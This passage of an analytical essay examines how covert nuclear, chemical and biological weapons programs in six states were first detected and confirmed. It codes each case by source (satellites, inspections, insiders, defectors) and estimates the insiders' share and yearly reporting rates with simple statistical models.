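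Much of the archive added detail to what governments already believed. It showed that the project's goal was five warheads and that planners had intended the plant at Fordow to make weapons-grade uranium. It also contained plans from 2003 for keeping the scientists together and continuing some work under other names after the main project closed. Nothing in it showed that Iran was building a bomb in 2018. Some of its papers matched the documents of 2004, which supported the case that those were genuine, but the match was unlikely to persuade anyone who suspected Israel of forging the 2004 documents, because Israel had also supplied the archive.

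The archive's addresses were more useful because inspectors could visit them. The IAEA compared the archive with information it already had and asked Iran about three places where the papers indicated undeclared nuclear work. Iran had razed one, Lavizan-Shian in Tehran, in 2003 and 2004. The agency asked to visit the other two, Varamin and Marivan, in January 2020. Iran refused for seven months, then let inspectors take samples in August and September. Laboratories found uranium particles in the samples from both sites.

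Inspectors learned of a fourth site from a separate Israeli tip. In September 2018 Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran kept nuclear equipment in a warehouse at Turquzabad, outside Tehran. Iran called the warehouse a carpet-cleaning works, and satellite pictures showed Iran moving containers out. Inspectors took samples in February 2019 and found processed uranium there too.

These particles are the strongest evidence against the claim that the whole archive was fabricated. Laboratories cannot tell from a particle who brought it to a site, and Iran has suggested sabotage, but it gave the IAEA no evidence of it. In May 2025, about 20 years after the undeclared work, the IAEA published its overall assessment of the four locations. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* summarizes the assessment as finding clear evidence that Iran had violated its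 safeguards obligations, but no evidence of a current illicit program.

Inspectors could follow the leads because Iran was then applying the Additional Protocol voluntarily. It stopped in February 2021.

The burglary counts as technical intelligence, like the computer intrusion in Syria. The burglars reportedly knew which of the warehouse's many safes to open, which suggests that someone who had worked there may have told them. If so, an insider deserves the credit, but Israel has not said whether the burglars had inside help.

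### What outsiders can see now

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and on June 22 the United States attacked three of them. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to its board dated June 4, the agency then withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. The agency and Iran agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on procedures for inspectors to return, but Iran ended the agreement in November. On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its remaining work in Iran.

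Since then, IAEA inspectors have seen almost nothing but the Bushehr power plant, though Iran has declared 22 facilities and one smaller location. They visited Bushehr from June 1 to 3, 2026. During the following quarter Iran let them into no facility at all, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. They returned to Bushehr in the autumn but went nowhere else, Murphy reported on November 19 in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). Iran lets inspectors into Bushehr because Russia insists, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council.

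The main worry is the uranium. The agency estimated that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The agency had measured all but 8 kilograms of it. By the agency's usual standard, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency now says it cannot provide any information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. It also hasn't been able to count Iran's centrifuges since February 2021, when it lost access to the workshops that make them. The bombing wrecked the three plants where Iran was known to be enriching uranium, but a small plant elsewhere could enrich more with stored centrifuges.

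On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. For once, as far as the public record shows, a state had declared a secret plant before anyone exposed it. The IAEA arranged to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Diplomats think the plant is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan. In November 2026 the agency told its members that it still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Iran has said only that the plant was "subjected to" attack.

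The agency now buys satellite pictures in place of visits, much as it did in 2002. They have shown damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and to the heavy-water plant that the exiles named in 2002. Early in 2026 they also showed regular traffic around the mouth of the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, but they could not show whether trucks there were carrying uranium, soil or cement. Grossi said in March that he believed a significant amount of the uranium was still there.

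Governments have better imagery and presumably some spies. In June 2025 Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists, several in their homes, so its intelligence services clearly knew a great deal about the program's staff. What they know about the uranium is not public. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) warned that without inspectors, each country would negotiate from its own intelligence estimate rather than from agreed facts.

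The United States apparently wants more informants. In November 2026 the State Department was offering up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear sites, equipment and scientists, according to Hindustan Times' *US offers reward up to $20 million for Iran's nuclear program information*. Clark and Sohn had also proposed rewards and asylum, but from the UN. An Iranian who accepts the American offer would be helping a country that has bombed Iran twice in a year, and Iran has executed people it accused of spying for Israel.

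### Coding Iran's disclosures

| Disclosure | Start | First alert | Confirmation | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program as a whole | 1985 | Intercepted telexes, early 1990s; otherwise as for Natanz | As for Natanz | Exile group, August 2002 |
| Natanz and Arak | By 2001 | Satellites and information on purchases, about late 2001; otherwise an unknown insider | The same American sources, mid-2002 | Exile group, August 2002 |
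| Weapons design | Late 1990s | Unknown source, 2004; otherwise a recruited agent or an exile group | Unknown source, 2004–05; otherwise inspection, 2019–20 | Press reports, 2005 |
| Fordow | 2006, perhaps earlier | Unknown source, by 2009; otherwise a recruited agent (Akbari), by April 2008 | Unknown source, by 2009; otherwise Akbari | Joint announcement, September 2009 |
| Sites traced through the archive | By 2003 | Theft of documents, 2018; otherwise a recruited agent | Inspection, 2020 | Israel, 2018, and later IAEA reports |

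The 2015 claim has no row because there was nothing to discover. The last row omits Turquzabad because the tip about it was separate, and the Isfahan plant because nobody outside Iran has confirmed anything about it yet.

The first alert came about seven years after the program as a whole began, and confirmation came after about 17. American analysts took roughly a year to identify Natanz itself. If the count started with the weapons project of the late 1990s instead, Natanz would be the first alert, because the telexes predate that project.

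The insiders' share of the four separate disclosures, counted by who gave the first alert, depends on who gets credit for Natanz, as shown below. The higher figure assumes that insiders also supplied the 2004 documents, revealed Fordow and provided the way into the archive.

| Natanz credited to | Insiders' share of the four disclosures | Program in the strict count? |
|---|---|---|
| A state's intelligence service | None, or up to three | No |
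| The exile group, as its own class | None, or up to three | No |
| An unknown insider | One, or up to four | Only if the telexes do not count |

The much-discussed dispute over Natanz therefore changes the share by a quarter, while the secrecy around the other three disclosures changes it by three quarters. Natanz matters more when Iran counts as a single program, as it does in the main count, because an insider who reported the site before late 2001 could then determine how the whole program is classified.

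Iran's program is in neither count in the main coding. It would belong in the broad count if analysts had needed a supplier's employee to understand what they saw at Natanz, which is possible given Tinner's position. But the Institute for Science and International Security correctly identified the plant from commercial photographs once it knew where to look, so the American analysts, with better pictures and intercepted orders, could probably have identified it without him.

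## What share insiders supplied, and how early

An insider was probably the first to alert outsiders to one of the eleven covert programs in the six states, Libya's purchase of centrifuges. Insiders mattered more for confirmation. In three of the programs, governments or inspectors could not have confirmed their suspicions around the time they did without someone from inside the program or its suppliers. Both figures could be a good deal higher, because the public record does not show who gave the first warning in five of the programs.

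The table below collects the main codings. It includes the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was a hidden treaty violation but not a weapon, and leaves out Iraq's chemical weapons, which its army used openly. "About" marks a date known only to within several years. In the last two columns, "open" means insiders get no credit in the main coding, but an unidentified source or a rival account could change that.

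| Program | Start | First alert | Confirmation | Public disclosure | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar | 1978 | Satellite, 1983 | Satellite, 1983 | Satellite photographs, 1983 | No | No |
| Soviet biological | 1971 | Satellite, 1975 | Defector, 1989 | Forced admission, 1992 | No | Yes |
| Soviet nerve agents | About 1975 | Unknown, about 1985 | Unknown, about 1985 | Insider, 1992 | Open | Open |
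| South Africa, nuclear | 1974 | Satellite, 1977 | Satellite, 1977 | Soviet accusations, 1977 | Open | Open |
| Libya, nuclear | 1995 | Probably a supplier's insiders, 2000 | Interdiction after an insider's tip, 2003 | Forced admission, 2003 | Probably | Yes |
| Libya, chemical | About 1983 | Unknown, by 1988 | Unknown, by 1988 | American accusation, 1988 | Open | Open |
| Iraq, nuclear | 1981–82 | Suspicious purchases, about 1988 | Defector, satellites and inspection, 1991 | Forced admission, 1991 | Open | Yes |
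| Iraq, biological | 1985 | Unknown, 1990 | Inspection, 1995 | Forced admission, 1995 | Open | Open |
| Syria, reactor | 2001 | Unknown, 2005 | Computer intrusion, 2007 | Israeli bombing, 2007 | Open | Open |
| Syria, chemical | About 1973 | Unknown, 1983 | Unknown, 1983 | American officials, about 1989 | Open | Open |
| Iran, nuclear | 1985 | Intercepted telexes, about 1992 | Satellites and information on purchases, 2002 | Exile group, 2002 | Open | Open |

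Some of the open entries are more likely to change than others. In South Africa and Iraq, the first alert may have come from a known insider. For South Africa, that is Dieter Gerhardt, the naval officer who spied for Moscow, and for Iraq, it is the California company that reported an Iraqi order for detonator parts. Nobody has publicly identified the first source for five more programs. Iran's strict entry would change only if the telexes do not count.

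The broad count has seven open entries, and six have a specific candidate: the Russian scientist said to have given Germany a nerve agent sample, Gerhardt, Hussein Kamel, the Syrian scientist whom an Israeli general mentioned, the CIA's chemist in Syria, and Urs Tinner in Iran's case. Libya's chemical program has no candidate.

### The insiders' share

One in eleven is 9 percent, but the chance that an insider gives the first alert to the next covert program may be different. If insiders gave the first alert in a quarter of all programs over the long run, a set of eleven could easily contain only one such case. A standard way to allow for this is to start by treating every long-run share from zero to 100 percent as equally likely, then give more weight to shares that make the observed cases more likely. For *k* insider cases out of *n*, this gives a Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*) distribution,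 whose average is (1 + *k*) / (2 + *n*).

For one case in eleven, the distribution is Beta(2, 11), which has an average of 2/13, or 15 percent, and 90 percent of its weight between 3 and 34 percent. The average is higher than the observed 9 percent because the method starts from an even spread, whose average is 50 percent, and eleven cases do not fully outweigh it.

The table gives the same calculation for each stage, by program and by site. Insiders get credit when they were the main source or an indispensable one. The rule for forced admissions also applies to public disclosure.

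| Stage | Programs, of 11 | 90% interval | Sites, of 19 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 1 | 3–34% | 2 | 4–28% |
| Confirmation | 3 | 12–53% | 3 | 7–34% |
| Public disclosure | 4 | 18–61% | 4 | 10–40% |

The first row gives the strict count and the second gives the broad count. The three programs counted at confirmation are the Soviet biological program, Libya's centrifuges and Iraq's nuclear program. Vil Mirzayanov's article on the nerve agents adds a fourth at public disclosure.

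The 19 sites include some work that was not tied to one location, such as Iran's weapons design. A site is listed if outsiders learned of it separately from the rest of its program.

| Source of the first alert | Sites |
|---|---|
| Insider | Biopreparat's research institutes; Libya's centrifuge orders |
| Satellites and other technical intelligence | Krasnoyarsk; the Sverdlovsk laboratory; the Kalahari test site; Iraq's calutron plants; Natanz and Arak; the sites in Iran's stolen archive |
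| Inspection | Al Hakam; the chemical weapons Syria kept after 2013 |
| Self-declaration | South Africa's bomb workshop; Libya's filled shells, which the government after Gaddafi reported |
| Unknown | The Soviet nerve agent institute; Rabta; al-Kibar; Syria's fuel store; Syria's original chemical stock; Iran's weapons design; Fordow |

Counting by site barely changes the insiders' share at first alert, which becomes 11 percent. The cases credited to insiders are more informative than the share. Satellites had little to detect in either Biopreparat or Libya, because Biopreparat's institutes passed for civilian laboratories and Libya's centrifuge parts were still in foreign workshops or at sea. Crediting an insider with revealing Biopreparat is partly a judgment call, because British analysts already knew the outline of the network when Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

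The intervals allow for the small number of cases but not for miscoded ones, which could matter more. If an intercepted message, rather than a supplier's employee, first pointed to Libya, the strict count is zero and the interval is 0 to 22 percent. If Gerhardt and the California company were first, the count is three and the interval is 12 to 53 percent. Leaving out the five programs whose first source is unknown gives one in six, with an interval of 5 to 52 percent.

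The broad count is even more sensitive. If all six candidates supplied necessary information, insiders contributed to nine of eleven programs, and the interval is 56 to 93 percent, which does not overlap with the interval for the main coding. A designer who uses the main figure of three in eleven is therefore accepting the published accounts of six disputed cases, and most of those accounts come from intelligence services with reasons to hide a human source.

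### How long the programs stayed secret

The next table shows how many years passed from the start of each program to the first alert and to confirmation, and what the state had built by confirmation.

| Program | Years to first alert | Years to confirmation | What existed at confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar | 5 | 5 | A ten-story building, unfinished |
| Soviet biological | 4 | 18 | Dozens of facilities, including plants able to make germs by the ton |
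| Soviet nerve agents | 10 | 10 | At least one new agent |
| South Africa, nuclear | 3 | 3 | Two test shafts, no finished weapon |
| Libya, nuclear | 5 | 8 | Small groups of centrifuges, no enriched uranium |
| Libya, chemical | 5 | 5 | A factory |
| Iraq, nuclear | 7 | 9 | Eight of 70 calutrons had run at the main plant before the bombing |
| Iraq, biological | 5 | 10 | Filled bombs and warheads, which Iraq said it had already destroyed |
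| Syria, reactor | 4 | 6 | A nearly complete reactor, no fuel loaded |
| Syria, chemical | 10 | 10 | A working capability |
| Iran, nuclear | 7 | 17 | Underground halls under construction at Natanz |

Among the eleven programs, the first alert came after a median of five years, and confirmation and public disclosure each came after a median of nine. The median for public disclosure is ten years if South Africa's program became public only when President de Klerk announced the weapons in 1993.

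Using different start dates changes the lags for individual programs a great deal but hardly affects the medians. Hansen, for example, writes that South Africa's prime minister authorized the first bomb in 1970, four years before the date de Klerk gave. Using the 1970 date would raise South Africa's first-alert lag from three years to seven but leave the median at five. Dating Libya's program from its experiments in the 1980s would not change the median either.

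Insiders do not seem to have been especially early. In the three programs where the broad count treats their information as necessary, it came 8, 9 and 18 years after the program started. The median time to confirmation for the other eight programs was 8 years. Three cases are too few to show a real difference, and insiders may have become necessary where other sources had been slow.

Governments confirmed all five nuclear programs before any of the states had a finished weapon. The five chemical and biological programs were further along when they were confirmed. The Soviet Union and Syria already had the weapons or agents, and Iraq had filled its germ bombs and, by its own account, got rid of them. Libya had at least built a factory. Making uranium or plutonium for a bomb takes large plants and several years, which gives outsiders more time to detect a nuclear program than a germ program.

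Early confirmation did not always stop the program, since South Africa's came to light fastest of all and still produced six bombs.

### The chance of a report in a given year

Unlike a share, the hazard rate accounts for time. It is the chance per year that a given kind of source reveals a program that is still secret. For insiders, the estimate is the number of first alerts they gave divided by the total number of years the programs stayed secret. The eleven programs stayed secret for a combined 65 years before their first alerts, one of which came from an insider, so the estimated rate is 1/65, or about 1.5 percent a year.

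The yearly rate of insider alerts should include the years of programs that satellites or some other source revealed first. Iran's program ran for about seven years before the telexes revealed it. Someone on its staff could have told a foreign government in any of those years, but as far as anyone knows, nobody did. Counting only programs that an insider revealed first would leave just Libya, with one alert in five years, and the rate would be 20 percent a year, thirteen times too high.

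If the rate is the same every year, the chance that an insider reports within *T* years is 1 − exp(−rate × *T*). The formula uses an exponential because a program can have only one first alert. Multiplying 1.5 percent by the number of years would count some programs twice and give a chance above 100 percent after 70 years. Over ten years, the formula gives 1 − exp(−10/65), or 14 percent.

| Evidence | Rate per year | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
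|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alerts, main coding (1 in 65 years) | 1.5% | 1.5% | 7% | 14% |
| First alerts, if Gerhardt and the California company were first (3 in 65 years) | 4.6% | 4.5% | 21% | 37% |
| Necessary information by confirmation (3 in 101 years) | 3.0% | 2.9% | 14% | 26% |

The last row uses the broad count and the years up to confirmation. It measures something slightly different, because after a first alert foreign services look for people to recruit and pay more attention to insiders who want to talk.

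The main rate is very uncertain because it is estimated from a single event. The equivalent of the Beta calculation for rates, which uses a gamma distribution, gives a 90 percent interval of about 0.5 to 7 percent a year. Over ten years, that is a 5 to 52 percent chance of an insider's report.

These figures give the chance that an insider would report a program if no other source did so first, but another source usually did. All sources together produced eleven first alerts in the same 65 years, a rate of 17 percent a year, which implies an 82 percent chance of some alert within ten years. An insider would be first in one-eleventh of those cases, or about 7 percent of all programs. The 82 percent figure is the relevant one for a government deciding whether it can hide a program. The insider rate matters most to the designers of an agreement without satellite monitoring, for whom the relevant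 figure is 14 percent.

A constant rate is a simplification. Few people know about a program in its first years, and staff who have told nobody for a decade may be unusually loyal or closely watched. There are too few insider reports to tell whether the chance of one rises or falls as a program ages.

### Seven states inside the nuclear treaty

The six states are in the table above because their programs are famous, so they may not be typical. Baker offers a partial check, relying on a Belfer Center history of nuclear programs. It counts seven non-nuclear-weapon states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the NPT. Four are in the table, and the other three are North Korea, South Korea and Yugoslavia.

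| State | How outsiders first learned of the program | Insider credit |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Suspicious purchases abroad | Broad |
| Iran | Intercepted telexes | Open |
| Libya | Probably a supplier's insiders | Strict (probably) and broad |
| Syria | Unknown source | Open |
| North Korea | American monitoring of construction at Yongbyon | None |
| South Korea | Attempts to buy sensitive plant abroad; original source uncertain | Open |
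| Yugoslavia | Unknown; detailed histories appeared after the country broke up | Open |

North Korea is the best-documented of the three additions. According to Hansen, American intelligence closely followed the construction of its plutonium reactor during the 1980s, and in 1989 CIA analysts identified what looked like a plant for separating plutonium from used fuel. North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. Inspectors then sampled nuclear waste and concluded that North Korea had separated more than the 90 grams of plutonium it admitted.

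An insider may have helped to expose North Korea's uranium enrichment, its second route to a bomb. By the autumn of 2002 the United States had evidence of a secret enrichment program, and Hansen thinks it most likely came from penetrating the Khan network. North Korea admitted to an enrichment plant only in 2010, when it told American visitors about one at Yongbyon. A count by site would include this as a possible insider case, but the count by program does not, because the plutonium work had revealed the weapons program long before.

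South Korea tried in the 1970s to buy a plutonium separation plant from France, and the United States pressed both countries until they gave up the sale. Baker notes that the IAEA missed South Korea's purchases and Yugoslavia's research. Yugoslavia planned to take material from its civilian nuclear facilities but canceled its program before doing so.

Among these seven states, insiders probably gave the first alert in one case (interval 5 to 47 percent) and supplied necessary information in two (11 to 60 percent). Adding the three new states to the original eleven programs gives one in fourteen (2 to 28 percent) on the strict count and three in fourteen (10 to 44 percent) on the broad one. The shares fall a little, but the check is weak because four of the seven states were in the original set and the origin of the first alert is uncertain in two of the other three.

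### What safeguards found by themselves

Inspectors did not give the first alert in any of the eleven programs. According to Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (2015), the IAEA reported no state for breaking a safeguards agreement in its first 34 years. It came closest in 1981, when its director general told the governing board that inspectors could no longer verify the fuel at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. He made clear that he was not alleging a breach, and both countries agreed to extra measures within a year.

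Since 1991 the agency has taken eight cases to its board. Findlay calls five of them serious (Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria) and three less so (Romania, South Korea and Egypt).

Baker reports that standard safeguards, without the Additional Protocol, missed secret sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. They have worked much better at declared plants, where Baker found no state that went beyond planning to divert a "significant quantity" of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a significant quantity as roughly enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. For the most sensitive material, it aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of that size. States that wanted a bomb mostly avoided the inspected plants and built others.

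The gap was partly deliberate. According to several experts cited by Baker, the negotiators of the standard agreement expected national intelligence agencies to find secret plants and tell the IAEA. Inspectors seldom asked for special inspections of undeclared sites, because in practice they first needed credible evidence of a violation. When North Korea refused such a request in 1993, the IAEA's board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council.

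The Additional Protocol's better record is hard to interpret. UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), written by Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, notes that none of the eight states had the protocol in force at the time. The protocol may deter violations, but because joining is voluntary, states with something to hide may also have chosen not to sign it. The agency also takes a long time to clear a state. Baker reports that for 2021 it had not finished assessing whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

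### Other counts

No published dataset seems to record how each covert program came to light. The closest is *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann, 2016), which covers 253 sensitive nuclear plants built between 1939 and 2012. It marks plants that a state may have built in secret, built with foreign help, or used for military purposes, but its description mentions no variable for who discovered them. Researchers could add one, and 253 plants would support much narrower uncertainty intervals than eleven programs, though unidentified sources would remain a problem.

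Baker comes closest to counting detection sources. Of four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites, he finds that tips from intelligence agencies mainly or entirely prompted the investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran. The fourth was Iraq, where inspectors had special powers after the 1991 war. As in the table above, inspectors get little credit for first alerts. North Korea is a less clear case than Baker's total suggests, because American information pointed inspectors to the suspect sites, but their own waste samples exposed the false plutonium figure.

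Baker's total does not show what share insiders supplied, because he does not trace the agencies' tips to their original sources. He says whistleblowers may also have helped the IAEA identify sites, but he does not count any.

Both counts tend to overlook reports from governments that took over after a regime fell. Romania's case came to the board in 1992 because its new government reported that scientists under the previous one had secretly reprocessed a small amount of nuclear fuel in December 1985. Libya's filled shells and much of Syria's nuclear fuel became known in a similar way. Such reports come too late for an agreement that relies on staff for warning.

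Hansen also reviews states that never joined the NPT, where the human sources varied widely. On Pakistan, American agencies combined satellite photographs with reports from recruited spies with access to the program, and Hansen judges that they knew almost as much about it as Pakistan's scientists. Pakistan would join the broad count if the recruited spies supplied something the photographs could not, and Hansen's account makes this likely but does not establish it. In India, American intelligence saw preparations for nuclear tests in 1982 and 1995, and warnings from Washington helped stop both. The CIA missed the preparations for India's 1998 tests. It had failed to recruit anyone who knew about them, and Indian engineers worked at night or when no satellite was overhead.

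## How secrecy and missing cases distort the count

The CIA did not know about India's 1998 nuclear tests until they took place. If a government had hidden a program equally well and then quietly dropped it, nobody could have counted it. Insiders gave the first alert in one of eleven programs and necessary information in three, but those figures cover only programs that came to light. For several of them, the public knows only what an intelligence service chose to release.

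### Programs that nobody found, or nobody started

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, repeats the philosopher David Coady's point that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still safe, so nobody can calculate what fraction of secrets come out. An undiscovered weapons program doesn't change the insiders' share of known discoveries, but it lowers the chance that an insider reports in a given year, because its staff kept quiet throughout.

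If two unknown programs had each lasted 15 years, insiders would have given the first alert once in 95 years of secrecy instead of once in 65. Within ten years, the chance of an insider's report would fall from 14 percent to 10, and the chance of an alert from any source from 82 percent to 69.

The programs missing from the count are probably small, such as hidden stores of warheads, which the National Academies thought satellites would be unlikely to find. If more such stores were discovered, insiders might well account for a larger share of the discoveries than they do for reactors and radars.

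Other programs may be missing from the count because a government feared informers and never started them. The Academies suggest that a duty to report violations could deter cheating, because a government can screen its staff but "could never be absolutely and forever certain of their loyalty." The governments that went ahead would then be those with unusually loyal or frightened employees, which would lower insiders' share of the revelations that can be counted. Satellites also deter programs, so the net effect on that share is uncertain. Nobody has documented a program that a government abandoned for fear of informers. The nearest case is Iraq, where officials chose an enrichment method partly to avoid attracting attention abroad but still pursued the program.

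### Hidden agents and famous defectors

Governments have strong reasons to hide a human source, who may still be in place or have relatives who could be punished, but they can show a satellite photograph with much less risk. The American officials who displayed pictures of Syria's reactor in 2008 refused to say what had led analysts to the region. Britain kept Vladimir Pasechnik's identity out of the newspapers for more than four years after he defected from the Soviet germ program. Anyone counting cases in 1993 would have found diplomatic protests and a confession by Boris Yeltsin, but no named insider.

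This secrecy lowers the share of discoveries publicly credited to insiders, though a service can also invent a spy to protect a technical source. During the Second World War, British officials at first disguised decrypted German messages as reports from a fictitious agent called Boniface. No such invented agent has come to light in the six states.

Publicity, however, biases the count toward insiders. Defectors have names and escape stories, and often write memoirs, while a photo interpreter's work may stay classified for decades. Zilinskas notes that what outsiders know about the Soviet germ program comes from civilian scientists who defected or later talked and wrote. The military officers who ran it have said nothing except to deny it. Because insiders supplied most of the history, historians can easily credit them with the discovery as well. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons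 from Russia* says that the program's full magnitude emerged only with the defections of 1989 and 1992. That is fair as a statement about scale, but a reader might wrongly conclude that nobody had suspected the program earlier. Satellite photographs had raised suspicions by 1975.

Intelligence successes also get less attention than failures. Alex Bollfrass of Harvard's Belfer Center points out in Good Authority, a political science site for the public, that inquiries and journalists expose failures but seldom report ordinary successes. He searched archives for American, British and German estimates of other countries' nuclear programs and found that successes were far more common than the famous failures suggest.

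### Sources that depend on one another

Crediting each discovery to a single source also hides how sources work together. In Syria, an unidentified source pointed to a region, analysts found the building in satellite images, and photographs from inside it showed what it was. In Iraq, inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya made more sense after an engineer had described the magnets. According to the Academies, the main problem in finding hidden stocks is knowing where to look, and a tip can solve it. An image can in turn help an interviewer decide which questions to ask.

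At the confirmation stage, technical intelligence was the main or an indispensable source in five of the eleven programs: the Soviet radar, South Africa's bomb, Iraq's nuclear program, Syria's reactor and Iran's enrichment plant. Insiders played that role in three programs, including Iraq's nuclear program. Losing either kind of source would therefore prevent more discoveries under a treaty than a table crediting each discovery to one source suggests.

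Because of this dependence, the strict count understates the insiders' share when their information turned an older, vaguer suspicion into proof. The broad count overstates what insiders could do alone, because governments believed some of them only after other evidence supported their accounts. Emigres' stories about anthrax in Sverdlovsk, for example, persuaded few people until analysts went back to the satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring.

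Bollfrass found that intelligence about a country's nuclear program tended to be more accurate when its civilian plants were under stricter international inspection, even where inspectors checked only declared sites. He thinks the inspectors' presence makes secret work harder to hide.

### The share under two opposite assumptions

Nobody has publicly identified the first source for five programs: the Soviet nerve agents, Libya's and Syria's chemical weapons, Iraq's germ program and Syria's reactor. The insiders' share depends mostly on these programs. It is lowest if insiders were the first source for none of them and highest if they were the first source for all five.

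| Assumption about the five unidentified sources | First alert by an insider | 90% interval | Necessary information from an insider | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None was an insider | 1 of 11 | 3–34% | 3 of 11 | 12–53% |
| All were insiders | 6 of 11 | 32–75% | 8 of 11 | 47–88% |

The intervals come from the same Beta calculation as the uncorrected shares. The upper figures could rise further. If Dieter Gerhardt in South Africa and the California company in Iraq's case were also the first to raise the alarm, insiders gave the first alert in eight cases. Urs Tinner would not add a ninth, because intercepted telexes had already made analysts suspect Iran. But if his information about Iran was necessary, he and Gerhardt would raise the second figure from eight to ten, leaving only the Siberian radar without an insider. The California company would not add to that figure, which already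 includes Iraq's nuclear program.

The yearly rate of insider reports changes just as much. If insiders gave the first alert once in 65 years of secrecy, the chance of an insider's report within ten years is 14 percent, rising to 60 percent if they gave it six times.

Insiders are unlikely to have been the first source in all five programs where that source is unknown, or in none of them. Among the six programs with a known first source, one source was probably an insider and five were not. If services concealed every kind of source equally often, the unknown sources would divide in the same proportion, adding a little under one insider. If the odds of concealment were five times higher for an insider, the unknown sources would divide evenly, adding 2.5 insiders for a total of 3.5 in eleven, or about a third. The factor of five is a guess, but services clearly guard agents more closely than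 photographs, so the true share of first alerts that came from insiders is probably above the 9 percent (one in eleven) in the known record.

### False reports and what they cost

Nobody seems to have measured how often insiders' reports of covert weapons turn out to be false. The public cases from the six states allow only a crude tally. Pasechnik, Ken Alibek, Vil Mirzayanov, Urs Tinner, Hussein Kamel and the Iraqi engineer who fled in 1991 were all correct that a program existed or had existed. Three Iraqis who claimed inside knowledge before the 2003 invasion were wrong: the civil engineer Adnan al-Haideri, Curveball, and the former major whom American intelligence had already declared a fabricator.

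Three false reports in nine is a poor estimate of the error rate. The count leaves out the many false reports that services discard without publishing, which would raise the rate, and the many accurate agents they keep secret, who would lower it. All three false reports also concerned one country, when officials in Washington were eager for such evidence. Exile groups add to the problem with false claims, such as the one in 2015 about a plant under a Tehran office.

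Curveball's story helped to justify a war, and an earlier false report, planted by the United States, may have helped to enlarge the Soviet germ program. According to Leitenberg, from 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence misleading information about American chemical and biological weapons. After President Nixon ended the American offensive germ program in November 1969, they used a double agent to claim that it was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA discovered this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The Soviet leadership approved the expansion of its own program at the end of 1971.

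The effect of the deception is disputed. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's joint history as saying that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of the Soviet anthrax program. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He relied on interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, and on the absence of any mention of it in Central Committee documents, though these date only from 1986 to 1992. Both statements could be correct if the false reports influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union planned to make but not whether it would violate the treaty.

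In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to former American germ warfare laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers. Zilinskas reports that Petrovsky complained afterward about the visit's "superficiality". Soviet advocates of germ weapons could still argue that the Americans had moved the work to companies and universities, which no visit to the old laboratories could disprove.

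### How often intelligence services get it wrong

False alarms have to be weighed against missed programs. By Bollfrass's count, American and British estimates of nuclear programs were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while those of continental European services were wrong half the time. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates. He calls the 2003 exaggeration of Iraq's weapons a major exception.

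The high success rate should be read with some caution, because most countries in most years are not building a bomb, and a service can often be right by saying so.

Other research has found the opposite pattern. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, cites earlier studies that found American forecasts tended to overestimate, with occasional underestimates. It finds, however, that the agencies did not habitually inflate the danger unless they expected an arms race. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. An analyst can exaggerate a government's wish for the bomb because its rival wants one, and still underestimate what its laboratories can do.

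In 1965 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee overestimated how quickly India could produce a nuclear weapon. In 1969 it made the opposite error, judging India unlikely to begin a weapons program within five years. It promised ministers six months' warning of a test in the atmosphere and more for a full-scale underground test, but acknowledged that India might conceal preparations for only a demonstration. Ministers had no such warning before India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974.

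These studies evaluate finished assessments, which already combine spies' reports with photographs and intercepts, so they cannot show whether insiders are more reliable than other sources. But if misses really are ten times as common as false alarms, an additional honest informant is more likely to correct an estimate that is too low than to confirm one that is too high. The comparison of India and Argentina also found that more information about a government's intentions did not by itself make assessments more accurate.

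### Why some staff talked and others did not

Larger programs contain more people who might talk, which may be why the Soviet germ program produced a senior defector and South Africa's bomb project, as far as anyone knows, did not. But Bollfrass found that analysts misjudged larger and more complex nuclear programs more often.

Dividing knowledge reduces what each person can reveal. According to Zilinskas, the Soviet germ program had a higher classification than even the nuclear program because it was about to become illegal under a treaty. Access required a special "F" clearance, which very few civilian officials and military officers held when the program began.

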